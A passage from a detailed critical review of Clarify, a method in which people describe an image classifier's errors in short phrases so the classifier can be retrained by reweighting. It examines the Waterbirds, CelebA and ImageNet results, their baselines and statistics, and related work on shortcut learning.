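Stromberg and colleagues tested what happens when 5% to 20% of shortcut labels are wrong. On CelebA, methods that relied on those labels lost much of their advantage, and by 10% they did worse than the researchers' own method, RAD-UW, which trains without shortcut labels. RAD-UW first fits a classifier so restricted that it can learn little except the shortcut, then gives extra weight to the images that classifier misclassifies. On Waterbirds, wrong labels made almost no difference. This is weak evidence that Clarify would tolerate wrong labels, because the researchers retrained on validation images, in which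 each class already has as many land as water backgrounds, so the weights had nothing to correct. Clarify retrains on the skewed training images, where the errors matter.

Their conclusion that the safest response to noisy labels is to ignore those labels is too strong for phrases. Like Just Train Twice, RAD-UW needs some correct group labels to choose its settings and assumes that the easiest pattern to learn is the unwanted one, whereas a phrase identifies the unwanted pattern directly.

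More recent work supports the emphasis on balance. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why retraining the last layer sometimes helps even on data as skewed as the original. Their measurements did not support their initial hypothesis that training compresses each class's features around an average dominated by the majority, and that held-out images escape this. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority images between 0.05 and 1 in both stages of training, keeping the total amount of data constant. Retraining gave a significant improvement only when its data were better balanced than the original training data.

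In their terms, the "forest" example raises the ratio from 0.05 to about 0.31. Hill and colleagues infer that deep feature reweighting, which uses perfectly balanced data, is probably the upper limit for any last-layer method without group labels. If they are right, Clarify can approach that limit only to the extent that its slices match the true groups. But an even split isn't always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

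*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao and Li, 2026) addresses a different kind of noise, in which some of the class labels are arbitrarily wrong. It gives an efficient algorithm for Group DRO whose solution is guaranteed to be within a constant factor of the best one. The guarantee covers a single artificial neuron with squared loss. It also assumes that the groups are known, so it would apply to mislabelled birds but not to images that CLIP has put in the wrong slice.

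### What weights cannot do

Reweighting can only use images already in the training set. If none of them showed a waterbird on land, every waterbird image that matched "forest" would be a false match. Giving those images more weight would teach the classifier nothing about waterbirds in forests, so new data would be needed.

A small minority group causes a milder version of the same problem. Delzer and Bender point out that the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set in deep feature reweighting, because every other group has to shrink to match it. If the set came from the training data, the 56 waterbirds on land would limit it to 224 images. Weighting keeps every image, and Stromberg and colleagues found that its results varied less from run to run than those from discarding images. But giving 56 images ten times the weight doesn't add any new ones. In one of Sagawa and colleagues'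 Group DRO models, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 percentage points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group.

They partly compensated by adding a term C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant chosen on validation data. The term raises the loss most for small groups, so training gives them more weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. Clarify's objective has no such term, although its slices can be just as small.

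Fixed weights, like Group DRO, can lose their effect when a large network fits every training image, because ten times a loss of almost zero is still almost zero. Byrd and Lipton, whom Sagawa and colleagues cite, found that weighting had little effect on neural networks without regularisation. But the effect doesn't always vanish. On Waterbirds, Group DRO with ordinary settings reached 76.9% on the worst group, compared with 60.0% for standard training. A stronger penalty on large parameters widened the gap, with 84.6% for Group DRO and 21.3% for standard training, because the network could no longer fit every image and the weights affected which ones it got right.

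Freezing CLIP reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A single layer has much less capacity to memorise pictures, but if a straight boundary can separate the classes perfectly, long training without regularisation still moves the last layer towards the boundary with the widest margin. Only the images closest to that boundary determine its position, and counting one of them ten times would not move it. In practice, training stops long before reaching this boundary. Hill and colleagues trained for ten times the usual number of steps and still had not reached it, so the weights can still affect the result.

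They also found that retraining only the last layer avoids some of the instability of reweighting a whole network. On CelebA, training the full network with equal class weights gave very poor worst-group accuracy. Retraining just its last layer on class-balanced data raised that accuracy to about the level of the best full-network training. The network's features were evidently still useful, and most of the problem was in the last layer.

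### More than one shortcut

A phrase covers one pattern, and many datasets have several. Suppose a photo agency's logo also appeared on 90% of the waterbird pictures and 10% of the landbird pictures, regardless of background. Balancing forest and water backgrounds would make the background less useful for classification but leave the logo as useful as before. Training would still adjust the last layer to lower the loss, so the layer could come to rely less on the background and more on the logo. The classifier would then do better on waterbirds in forests and worse on waterbirds without a logo.

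According to the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2022) showed that suppressing one shortcut increases a model's dependence on others. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds or CelebA would not reveal such a shift, because each dataset defines its groups by a single shortcut. A classifier could improve on all four groups while getting worse on a pattern that nobody has labelled.

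Clarify keeps only the highest-scoring phrase for each class, so it can leave other errors in that class uncorrected. Participants in the user study noticed that the CelebA classifier had trouble with blond men and also with darker shades of blond. Correcting one of these patterns may not correct the other. An annotator could retrain with the first phrase, look at the new errors and write a second phrase, but if the second replaced the first, the original shortcut could return.

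Using several phrases at once would require more slices. Two phrases divide a class into four slices, and five divide it into 32. This is feasible for a large dataset such as CelebA, where Sagawa and colleagues' lipstick experiment used 64 groups. But an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 training images, so five phrases would leave an average of 40 per slice. CLIP's mistakes would also accumulate. If each of the five phrases sorted 90% of the images correctly and the mistakes were independent, only 59% of the images would end up in the right slice.

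## How much do the retrained classifiers improve?

Lee and colleagues tested Clarify on Waterbirds and CelebA, where group labels let them check whether a phrase helped, and on ImageNet, where nobody had labelled the shortcuts. People recruited online wrote the phrases for the first two datasets, and the researchers wrote those for ImageNet.

### The user study

The 26 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They needed no knowledge of machine learning, but they had to live in the USA, have English as their primary language and have some programming experience. They also needed more than 50 earlier submissions on Prolific and an approval rate of at least 95%. Lee and colleagues list these filters alongside their code.

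After a brief tutorial, each participant described the errors in one class of each dataset. The classifier was a single trained layer on top of CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder. Lee and colleagues then retrained that layer with every phrase and compared the results with those of other methods. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
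|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class prompt | 36.6 | 92.2 | 74.0 | 81.9 |
| Group prompt | 55.9 | 87.8 | 70.8 | 82.6 |
| Standard training | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| Class-balanced training | 48.6 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Worst-class training | 55.9 | 95.8 | 56.9 | 94.1 |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| Clarify, researchers' phrase | 75.7 | 83.8 | 89.1 | 92.1 |
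| DFR | 78.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.9 |
| Group DRO | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

The two prompt methods require no training. CLIP compares each image with a short text for each class, or for each group, and picks the closest text. The next three methods use only class labels. Class-balanced training gives every class equal total weight, and worst-class training concentrates on whichever class currently has the higher loss. DFR and Group DRO use group labels.

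The classifiers improved much more on CelebA than on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the average participant's classifier reached 83.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 31.1% for standard training, and came within seven points of the methods that use group labels. On Waterbirds, the average participant's classifier improved on standard training by 6.4 points and was about nine points below DFR.

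Participants' results also varied more on Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points compared with 3.1 on CelebA. If the results were normally distributed, about a quarter of participants would have scored below standard training on Waterbirds, while almost none would have scored below the class prompt on CelebA, which was the strongest method without group labels at 74.0%.

The datasets probably explain part of this difference, since one phrase can remove most of the shortcut in CelebA but not in Waterbirds. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) notes that some of CelebA's labels are wrong. No method can do well on mislabeled pictures, which may be why the best participant, the researchers, DFR and Group DRO all scored between 88% and 91%.

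### Each participant's best phrase

Most participants typed several phrases. For each person, Lee and colleagues kept the phrase whose retrained classifier had the highest worst-group accuracy, and the averages in the table cover only those phrases. A real user couldn't choose this way, because measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels, and Clarify is meant for people who don't have them. In normal use, the software would keep the phrase with the highest Error Score, which was not always the phrase that worked best.

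This choice could account for a good part of the Waterbirds result. Suppose a participant tries three phrases, and the resulting accuracies have a standard deviation of 7.5 points (an invented figure). The best of the three will be about 6.3 points above the average phrase, which is nearly the whole advantage over standard training. Some of the variation between phrases reflects real differences in quality, but a user without group labels has no reliable way to pick the better ones. The averages therefore show what the participants could have achieved if someone had told each of them which phrase to keep.

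The best participant's 82.5% involves a second selection, because it is the highest of 26 people's results. If results were normally distributed with the average of 69.8% and standard deviation of 9.0, the highest of 26 would typically be around 87%, so 82.5% is not a sign of unusual skill. It does show that a phrase written in two minutes can sometimes match Group DRO, which had every group label.

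### A gain of 7.3 points or 17.1

Lee and colleagues have published two different figures for the average gain in worst-group accuracy in the user study. The 2023 workshop abstract, *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*, reports 7.3% across the two datasets, and the 2024 paper reports 17.1%. The ImageNet results are identical in both.

Neither figure comes with a named baseline. The next table subtracts each possible baseline from the average participant's results, in percentage points.

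| Baseline | Gain on Waterbirds | Gain on CelebA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 6.4 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Class prompt | 33.2 | 9.7 | 21.5 |
| Worst-class training | 13.9 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
| Class-balanced training | 21.2 | 17.9 | 19.6 |
| Group prompt | 13.9 | 12.9 | 13.4 |
| Better of the three trained baselines on each dataset | 6.4 | 17.9 | 12.2 |
| Best of all five on each dataset | 6.4 | 9.7 | 8.1 |

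No row gives 17.1 or 7.3. The last row is close to the workshop figure, but Lee and colleagues may have revised the study between the two versions, so the similarity could be a coincidence. A developer who has class labels but no group labels could try all five baselines, but would need some group labels to know which had worked best. For that developer, the gain from Clarify is between 8 and 20 points, before adjusting for the selection of each participant's best phrase.

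The baseline scores also depend on who ran the training. In Lee and colleagues' own runs, standard training scored 63.4% on Waterbirds and 31.1% on CelebA. They also list Zhang and Ré's (2022) results for the same method and encoder, which are 7.9% and 11.9%. The 55-point difference on Waterbirds is far larger than the effect of any phrase in the study. Lee and colleagues were right to run their own baseline, because Clarify would have looked much better against the published one.

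Class balance matters most on CelebA, where only 15% of the training images show blond people. Giving the two classes equal weight raises worst-group accuracy from 31.1% to 65.8% without anyone describing an error, which is two thirds of Clarify's gain over standard training. Clarify's retraining may also change the balance between classes, depending on how much weight the other class receives. Some of its improvement on CelebA could therefore come from extra weight on all blond faces, which any phrase would have produced.

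A control experiment could settle this. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a correction method in which a teacher compares each altered image with the original and decides whether to add it to the training data. The researchers included a "random teacher" that accepts or rejects altered images with equal probability, to check whether the improvement comes from the feedback and not just from the additional images. The equivalent for Clarify, which Lee and colleagues do not report, would be to split the blond faces at random into two slices of the same sizes as those a real phrase produces. Balancing random slices leaves the proportion of men unchanged on average, so any improvement would have to come from the class's total weight.

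The paper reports that the improvements are statistically significant, with F(1, 24) = 12.96 on Waterbirds and F(1, 24) = 262.44 on CelebA. These figures are from a single-factor analysis of variance, which compares the differences between conditions with the variation within each condition. The first number in brackets is the number of conditions minus one, and the second is the number of observations minus the number of conditions, so F(1, 24) implies two conditions and 26 observations. The 26 participants would account for all of these observations, leaving none for the baseline.

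Two explanations roughly fit the published averages and standard deviations:

- The analysis compared 25 participants with a single baseline run. The F values then imply a baseline of about 37% on Waterbirds and 32% on CelebA, close to the class prompt (36.6%) and standard training (31.1%). Each is a weak baseline for its dataset.
- The analysis compared all 26 participants with a fixed number. The implied baselines are then about 63.4% and 73.8%, close to the strongest method without group labels on each dataset. However, such a test should have given F(1, 25).

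The second would be much better evidence than the first. Lee and colleagues also ran follow-up tests between all pairs of methods. Such tests need more than two conditions, so the reported F values can't describe the whole analysis. In any case, a significance test on each participant's best phrase can't correct for having picked the best phrase.

### The cost in average accuracy

For the average participant, retraining lowered overall accuracy on Waterbirds from 96.0% to 84.1%, with groups weighted by their share of the training set. Overall accuracy on CelebA fell much less, from 95.4% to 93.2%.

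The extra errors on Waterbirds must be mostly on the common pictures, which show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. If the average weights groups by their share of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues' does, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water make up only 5% of it. After retraining, accuracy is at least 69.8% in every group, so these two groups account for at most 1.5 of the 15.9 percentage points of error, and the common pictures account for the rest. Accuracy on the common pictures was at least 95.8% with standard training and at most about 85% after retraining.

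Researchers often measure robustness by the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, which can overstate the benefit of trading the first for the second. On Waterbirds, the gap shrank by 18.3 points, from 32.6 to 14.3 (Lee and colleagues' table gives 13.3, which doesn't match the two accuracies). But 11.9 of those points came from a drop in average accuracy, and only 6.4 from a rise in worst-group accuracy.

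The results don't show which group was worst after retraining. If it was still waterbirds on land, that group gained 6.4 points while the common pictures lost at least 11. If another group was worst, such as landbirds on water, waterbirds on land improved by more than 6.4 points. The second possibility is quite plausible because participants described only one class.

Some loss of average accuracy is normal. Group DRO, using the same encoder, averaged 88.1%, nearly eight points below standard training, and its worst-group accuracy was 81.3%. The best participant's classifier had a slightly higher worst-group accuracy than Group DRO and a better average, 90.7%. A good phrase therefore doesn't have to lower the average by 12 points, although the researchers' own phrase did, despite their expertise.

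The original classifier would be the better choice for sorting pictures that resemble the training set. The retrained one makes more sense if waterbirds on land will be common in the pictures it sorts, or if errors on them are especially serious.

### A larger image encoder

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with ViT-L/14, the larger CLIP encoder that Clarify also uses to match phrases with images. They used only their own phrases this time, so there are no results for participants.

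| Method (ViT-L/14) | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.5 | 97.4 | 25.7 | 94.6 |
| Class-balanced training | 71.1 | 97.2 | 63.7 | 92.6 |
| Clarify, researchers' phrase | 81.8 | 96.8 | 88.8 | 90.9 |
| DFR | 85.9 | 93.5 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Group DRO | 88.5 | 92.7 | 88.1 | 91.1 |

On Waterbirds, the phrase adds only 2.3 points to standard training with the larger encoder, compared with 12.3 points for the researchers' phrase with the smaller one. Switching encoders without any phrase adds 16.1 points. A developer with the smaller encoder who wanted better results on waterbirds in forests would therefore gain more by replacing the encoder than by describing the errors. The figures are averages over three training runs, and variation between runs could matter for a gain as small as 2.3 points. The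 phrase now lowers average accuracy by only 0.6 points, though.

On CelebA, by contrast, the larger encoder does slightly worse than the smaller one with standard training, and the phrase raises worst-group accuracy from 25.7% to 88.8%, as high as Group DRO. The gain over class-balanced training is still 25.1 points. A better encoder evidently doesn't solve every shortcut problem. One possible reason is that ViT-L/14 represents birds much more clearly than ResNet-50 does, so the last layer needs the background less, whereas both encoders represent gender very clearly and "blond" has no sharp boundary. Nobody has tested this explanation.

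Retraining also has much less room to improve a classifier when the shortcut is mild. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* tests versions of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in 70% to 100% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy with standard training was 84.4% at 70%, 71.3% at the usual 95%, and 30.3% at 100%. The paper's classifier differs from Clarify's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Reweighting images with a phrase wouldn't help in the 100% version, because it has no training images with a mismatched background to give more weight to.

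Lee and colleagues conclude that Clarify consistently outperforms methods that use only text prompts or class labels, but their longer table contains some exceptions. With ResNet-50, the contrastive adapter, which trains a small additional network on top of CLIP's features, reached 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, higher than any Clarify result on that encoder. WiSE-FT, which blends a fine-tuned model with the original, reached 85.6% on CelebA, higher than the average participant's result with Clarify. Lee and colleagues list both separately, as methods with additional parameters, but neither needs anyone to describe the errors. With ViT-L/14, the contrastive adapter was better than Clarify on Waterbirds (86.9%) and worse on CelebA (84.6%).

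The paper also compares Clarify with RoboShot, an automated method that uses a language model to adjust CLIP's prompts. With ViT-L/14, RoboShot reached 45.2% on Waterbirds and 82.6% on CelebA. Most of Clarify's lead on Waterbirds comes from training on labelled images, which RoboShot doesn't do, since standard training alone beats RoboShot by 34 points there. On CelebA, standard training is far behind RoboShot, so Clarify's lead is due entirely to the human-written phrase.

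### Thirty-one phrases for ImageNet

For ImageNet, Lee and colleagues wrote one phrase for each of 31 classes and used ViT-L/14 throughout. Each phrase divides the class's validation images into two slices, and the minority split is the one on which the standard classifier does worse. Retraining with the phrases raised average accuracy on the minority splits from 21.1% to 28.7%. Accuracy over the whole dataset fell by 0.2%.

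This is a modest improvement, and the retrained classifier still gets more than 70% of the minority images wrong. Retraining also probably introduced more errors than it fixed. The 0.2% drop in overall accuracy amounts to about 100 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The 31 classes have 1,550 validation images in total, so even if half of those were in minority splits, a gain of 7.6 percentage points would add only about 59 correct predictions. Retraining can still be worthwhile if the errors it fixed were systematic and the new ones are scattered over many classes, but the overall figures don't show whether that is the case.

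Lee and colleagues also measured the gain on the minority splits with the same validation images they had used to write the phrases, set the thresholds and calculate the Error Scores. With only 50 images per class, this reuse makes the original classifier look worse on those splits than it would on new images, and it can make almost any change to the classifier look like an improvement.

For example, suppose the classifier gets 30 of a class's 50 images right and 20 wrong, and the phrase has nothing to do with the errors. By luck, the best threshold picks out 10 images, 7 of which are wrong, so accuracy on this slice is 30%. A second classifier is equally accurate overall but makes slightly different mistakes. It corrects 4 of the 20 errors and gets 4 of the 30 correct images wrong, again without any connection to the phrase. On average, the slice gains 1.4 correct images and loses 0.4, so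 its accuracy rises from 30% to 40% even though nothing has been repaired. This happens because the researcher chose the slice for its unusual number of errors, and the second classifier doesn't share all of them.

This effect probably doesn't explain the whole gain. When Lee and colleagues retrained with keywords from Bias-to-Text, an automated pipeline, accuracy on the corresponding minority splits fell slightly, from 45.2% to 44.3%. Reweighting therefore doesn't raise accuracy on every selected slice. But those slices started with far fewer errors, so luck probably played less of a part in their selection, and they're only a partial control.

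A second test set, ImageNet-V2, offers a better check because Lee and colleagues didn't use it to write phrases. It is a newer collection of photographs for the same 1,000 classes. They found that the original classifier did worse on the minority split in 25 of the 31 classes. If the phrases had picked up only noise, about half of the classes would have shown this, and the chance of 25 or more doing so would have been about 1 in 2,300. Most of the phrases therefore describe a real difference in difficulty. ImageNet-V2 has only about ten images per class, so it is much less informative about any single phrase, including the six that failed.

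That test covers only the original classifier, not the retrained one. It supports the claim that people can find groups of difficult images in ImageNet, but not the increase from 21.1% to 28.7%. It would take very little extra work to run the retrained classifier on ImageNet-V2, or to write the phrases from half of the validation images and measure accuracy on the other half, although the split would leave only 25 images per class for each purpose.

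### Shortcuts and ambiguous labels

A phrase can describe a real difference in difficulty without describing a shortcut. For the class "cup", the phrase is "tea cup", which describes a subtype that the classifier handles badly. There may be no misleading feature for the classifier to ignore. "Snow weasel" for "weasel" and "black minivan" for "minivan" are similar. Lee and colleagues call the 31 findings "spurious correlations" in the workshop abstract and "hard subpopulations" in a later one. The later term fits these examples better.

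In other cases the label may be the problem. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, even if the picture shows objects from several classes. The phrase for "space bar" is "computer mouse", which is also a class. The phrase for "mouse" is "desk and laptop", and laptops have a class too. If a picture of a laptop and a mouse is labeled "mouse", the answer "laptop" counts as an error, though most people would accept it.

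Lee and colleagues' main example, sliding doors on cars, has two possible explanations. The standard classifier recognises sliding doors inside buildings but is wrong about all the sliding doors on cars in the validation set. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut: sliding doors rarely appear with cars in the training images, so the classifier treats a car as evidence against a sliding door. This may well be right, but a picture of a sliding door on a car is often also a picture of a minivan, and the classifier may have labelled the vehicle. If so, reweighting would teach it to label some pictures of vans "sliding door", and could make it worse at recognising minivans. Checking which class the classifier chose would help distinguish the two explanations.

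Some phrases look more like shortcuts. "Museum display" for "breastplate" describes only the surroundings. "Tall grass" for "partridge" also describes the background, although the grass may just hide the bird. Reweighting could help in all these cases, since it also gives more weight to a neglected subtype or to birds that are hard to see. However, the 31 phrases can't all be counted as shortcuts.

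### Replications and later work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of these results. The annotation would be fairly easy to repeat with the public code, but anyone repeating the retraining would have to choose the details that Lee and colleagues don't specify.

In October 2026, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* still described Waterbirds and CelebA as widely used and tested its method on both, so outdated benchmarks aren't the reason. Later papers on correcting classifiers usually compare their methods with older ones instead. *LADDER* (2024), for example, reports that its automated pipeline outperforms standard training, Just Train Twice, Group DRO and DFR across several network architectures.

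The later study most like Clarify's is by Enouen and Galhotra, who ran six sessions with computer science graduate students. In each session, the student marked unwanted concepts for two kinds of concept-based classifier, on the Waterbirds and MetaShift datasets. The students chose concepts from a list and had more technical training than Clarify's participants, so the study doesn't test whether ordinary people can write useful phrases.

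There is better evidence that, once descriptions are written, CLIP can use them to sort images into groups good enough for retraining, at least with several descriptions per class. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a system that examines a classifier using only its output probabilities. It generates images that the classifier confidently assigns to a class, and a vision-language model writes five short descriptions of each. CLIP then uses the descriptions to sort the training images into groups, and DRO retrains a classifier on them. Worst-group accuracy reached 88.6% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, where it matched DRO with the true groups.

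These figures don't show that the automated descriptions are 19 points better than the average participant's phrase on Waterbirds, because the systems differ in more than who writes the text. The results for standard training show how much the choice of classifier and the details of training can change worst-group accuracy. A fair comparison would use the same classifier, retraining procedure and number of phrases.

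Lee and colleagues published the phrases that participants typed, so another group could retrain a classifier with each one and average the results for the phrases with the highest Error Scores. This reanalysis would require no new participants and would show how much improvement a user without group labels should expect.

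## What makes a phrase good or bad?

A useful phrase must be true of the classifier's errors and less true of its correct predictions, CLIP must match it to the right images, and retraining on the resulting slices must improve the classifier. Lee and colleagues published the phrases their 26 participants typed, and there seem to be failures of all three kinds among them.

### From "forest" to "been generated by ai"

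Lee and colleagues don't report the accuracy each phrase led to, so the entries in this table are inferences from how the method works.

| Phrase | True mainly of the errors? | Can CLIP match it? | Would retraining help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "forest" (Waterbirds) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if few water pictures match by mistake |
| "no water" (Waterbirds) | Yes | Doubtful, because of the negation | Only if the slices come out right |
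| "birds" (Waterbirds) | No, every picture shows a bird | Yes | Unlikely |
| "been generated by ai" (Waterbirds) | No, every picture is a composite | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| "men" (CelebA) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "darker blond hair" (CelebA) | Yes | Probably | Perhaps, but the benchmark has no group for it |

One participant completed the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have..." with "been generated by ai", perhaps because the birds look pasted in. But the correctly classified birds are pasted in too, so the phrase can't separate them from the misclassified ones.

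Another participant typed "a bird with no head or as landbirds and a red outline". The outline was probably part of the web page, since someone else described looking for a pattern among the "red (incorrect) squares". CLIP scores the photograph without the outline, so it couldn't have matched that part of the phrase. One participant's most effective phrase on Waterbirds was just "red", which may also have come from the outline.

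For a few participants, the highest-scoring phrase was "water". Most of the other phrases are about trees and forests, which suggests the participants were looking at misclassified waterbirds on land. In that case, "water" describes the pictures the classifier gets right. The participants who typed it may have named what the classifier relies on instead of what its errors have in common. The two are easy to confuse, and Lee and colleagues themselves give "water background" as an example of what a user might write.

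### "Men" and "buns"

For each participant, Lee and colleagues list the phrase with the highest Error Score and the phrase that led to the highest worst-group accuracy. If the score reliably identified the phrase that improves accuracy most, the two phrases would match for nearly every participant.

| Dataset | Examples with the highest Error Score | Examples with the highest worst-group accuracy |
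|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | "forest", "trees", "water", "ducks", "waterfowl", "wings" | "forest", "trees", "no water", "leaves", "beak", "red" |
| CelebA | "men" (at least eight times), "males", "darker blond hair", "grey" | "men" (twice), "short hair", "curls", "buns", "pink", "red", "smiles" |

The lists overlap considerably for Waterbirds but not for CelebA. At least eight participants got their highest Error Score with "men", but only two got their highest worst-group accuracy with that word alone. At least six therefore typed something else that gave higher worst-group accuracy, even though gender is the shortcut the benchmark measures.

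The differences in accuracy may have been tiny, since a phrase can replace "men" in the list by scoring a fraction of a point higher. Retraining with "men" may also have helped blond men so much that another group then had the lowest accuracy. A phrase that lowered that group's accuracy less would then rank above "men".

The score also covers errors that the benchmark doesn't measure. The classifier makes errors on pictures of women with darker blond hair, so a phrase about them can score well. But CelebA's groups don't distinguish shades of blond, so worst-group accuracy may not change even if the classifier gets better at those pictures.

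Lee and colleagues report that participants found descriptions whose Error Scores matched or exceeded those of the researchers' own. Yet the researchers' phrases led to better worst-group accuracy than the average participant's best phrase, by about six points on Waterbirds and five on CelebA. This is further evidence that a high Error Score doesn't guarantee a better classifier.

### Would an irrelevant phrase work too?

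The most effective phrases for CelebA also include "smiles", "glasses" and "white backgrounds". None of these describes the shortcut, so it is unclear how much a phrase's meaning matters.

The published averages give a partial answer. The list has 26 entries, one per participant, and nine of them mention gender or short hair. Worst-group accuracy for all 26 averaged 83.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. When n values have standard deviation s, the average of any k of them can differ from the overall average by at most

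$$s\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(n-k)}{nk}}=3.1\sqrt{\frac{25\times 9}{26\times 17}}\approx 2.2$$

The 17 phrases that mention neither gender nor short hair must therefore have averaged at least 81.5%, compared with 65.8% for weighting the two classes equally. The other nine averaged at most 87.9%, so they were at most 6.4 points ahead. Both averages are inflated because they include only each participant's best phrases, but most of the improvement on CelebA evidently didn't depend on naming the shortcut.

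Some of the 17 phrases may have worked as stand-ins for gender. People with buns, like people with short hair, have little visible hair, so CLIP may have given men fairly high scores for "buns". Sagawa and colleagues' experiment with "wearing lipstick" showed that a rough stand-in for gender can be useful.

Alternatively, almost any phrase might have helped. CLIP can rank images against even a meaningless phrase, and the top-ranked images may just be unusual, for instance blurred or badly cropped. Giving them extra weight could help if they come disproportionately from the minority group. With slice balancing, the effect would probably be small. If a phrase matched 10% of the majority and 20% of the minority, the minority's share of the weight would rise only from 5% to 7%. The worst-slice version could shift more weight, and either version might change the total weight of the class.

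Descriptions can improve CLIP's accuracy for reasons unrelated to their meaning. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) examined a method that compares each image with several descriptions of each class, written by a language model. Random words and characters worked about as well as the descriptions, because much of the benefit came from averaging over several texts. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) removed the averaging and used only the best-matching description for each class. Accuracy with the language model's descriptions then fell on six of seven datasets.

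Clarify uses one phrase and retrains the classifier, so averaging can't explain its results. Lee and colleagues don't report the same kind of control, but it would still be informative. They could retrain with strings of random characters, or swap phrases between the datasets, using "sandy beaches" for blond faces and "curly hair" for waterbirds. An irrelevant phrase would test whether any visually consistent division of the images helps, as well as the effect of the class's total weight, which is all that purely random slices would test.

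For a fair comparison, the control phrases would need the same advantages as the real ones. The software would choose their thresholds by Error Score, and the researchers would keep the best of several phrases for each simulated participant. If a control phrase such as "sandy beaches" then reached 80% on CelebA, the real participants' insight into the errors would explain little of the improvement on that dataset.

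### How often are people right about a model's errors?

A phrase can help for the wrong reason, so it makes sense to check separately whether it is true. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) did this with 15 computer science students who had some training in machine learning. The students described the errors of a model that detects objects in everyday photographs, where an error meant missing an object that was there.

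Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs, with the errors marked in red. The photographs in each set showed the same kind of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. Some sets came from Domino or PlaneSpot, two algorithms that look for groups of similar images on which a model often fails. The others were random selections of errors, for comparison. The students didn't know which method had produced a set. They wrote one description per set, marked the photographs that matched it and rated how hard it was to write.

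Three students described each of 60 sets, producing 180 descriptions. To check each description, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find other photographs that might fit it, looked through up to 80 of them and kept up to 40 that did fit. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a comparison sample of the same object. They found the required minimum of 15 fitting photographs for 136 descriptions, of which 70 (51%) were correct.

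| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Average number of the 20 photographs that fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference in correctness between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The students found sets from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors, but still described PlaneSpot's sets incorrectly about half the time.

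The number of photographs that fitted a description did not predict whether it was correct. The correlation was 0.06 for sets from the two algorithms. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of those sets.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a model recognises most giraffes standing near zebras but misses a few. An algorithm could group the few it misses, and a student would find the group convincing. The phrase "giraffes with zebras" would describe those photographs accurately but would be wrong about the model, which recognises most such giraffes.

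People also described the same pictures differently. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' sets, such as one they described as broccoli on pizza. For 30%, all three descriptions were different. A single annotator's phrase therefore depends partly on who the annotator is, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss several candidate descriptions.

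The 51% figure depends on how they checked the descriptions. It fell to 37% when they compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy on all photographs of the object, and rose to 68% when they also changed how they used CLIP to find examples. Domino ranked first and random errors last in every version of the check, so the comparison between sources is more reliable than the overall percentage.

### What a live score can catch

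The students had no way to test their ideas, and several wanted to see the model's results on more photographs. Clarify lets users test a phrase immediately with its Error Score. "Giraffes with zebras" would score close to 0 if it matched the same share of correct predictions as of errors, so the score protects against the most misleading kind of set in Johnson and colleagues' study.

The software calculates the figure for a phrase on the same images that gave the user the idea, so the figure can't be used to confirm that the pattern holds elsewhere. The calculation also relies on CLIP to decide which images fit the phrase. In a small test with five descriptions, Johnson and colleagues looked at the 80 photographs that CLIP ranked highest for each and found that only 48% fitted.

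They got better matches by comparing each photograph with both the description and the name of the class. Ranking by the relative likelihood of the two texts is equivalent to ranking by the difference

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,T_{\text{description}})-\mathrm{sim}(I,T_{\text{class}})$$

Subtracting the similarity to "a giraffe" raised the share of matching photographs to 75%. Every candidate already shows a giraffe, but a search for "a giraffe with zebras" can return photographs that look especially like a giraffe and contain no zebras. The subtraction removes much of that effect.

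Clarify also searches within a single class, so it could use the same calculation with almost no extra computation. The result casts some doubt on Lee and colleagues' suggestion to try "red square" when "red" doesn't work, since every image in the class is already a square. But the images that match better may not be more typical. Among the photographs that did fit, the detector's accuracy was 47% with the ordinary search and 30% with the modified one, so the choice of search affects how serious a failure appears.

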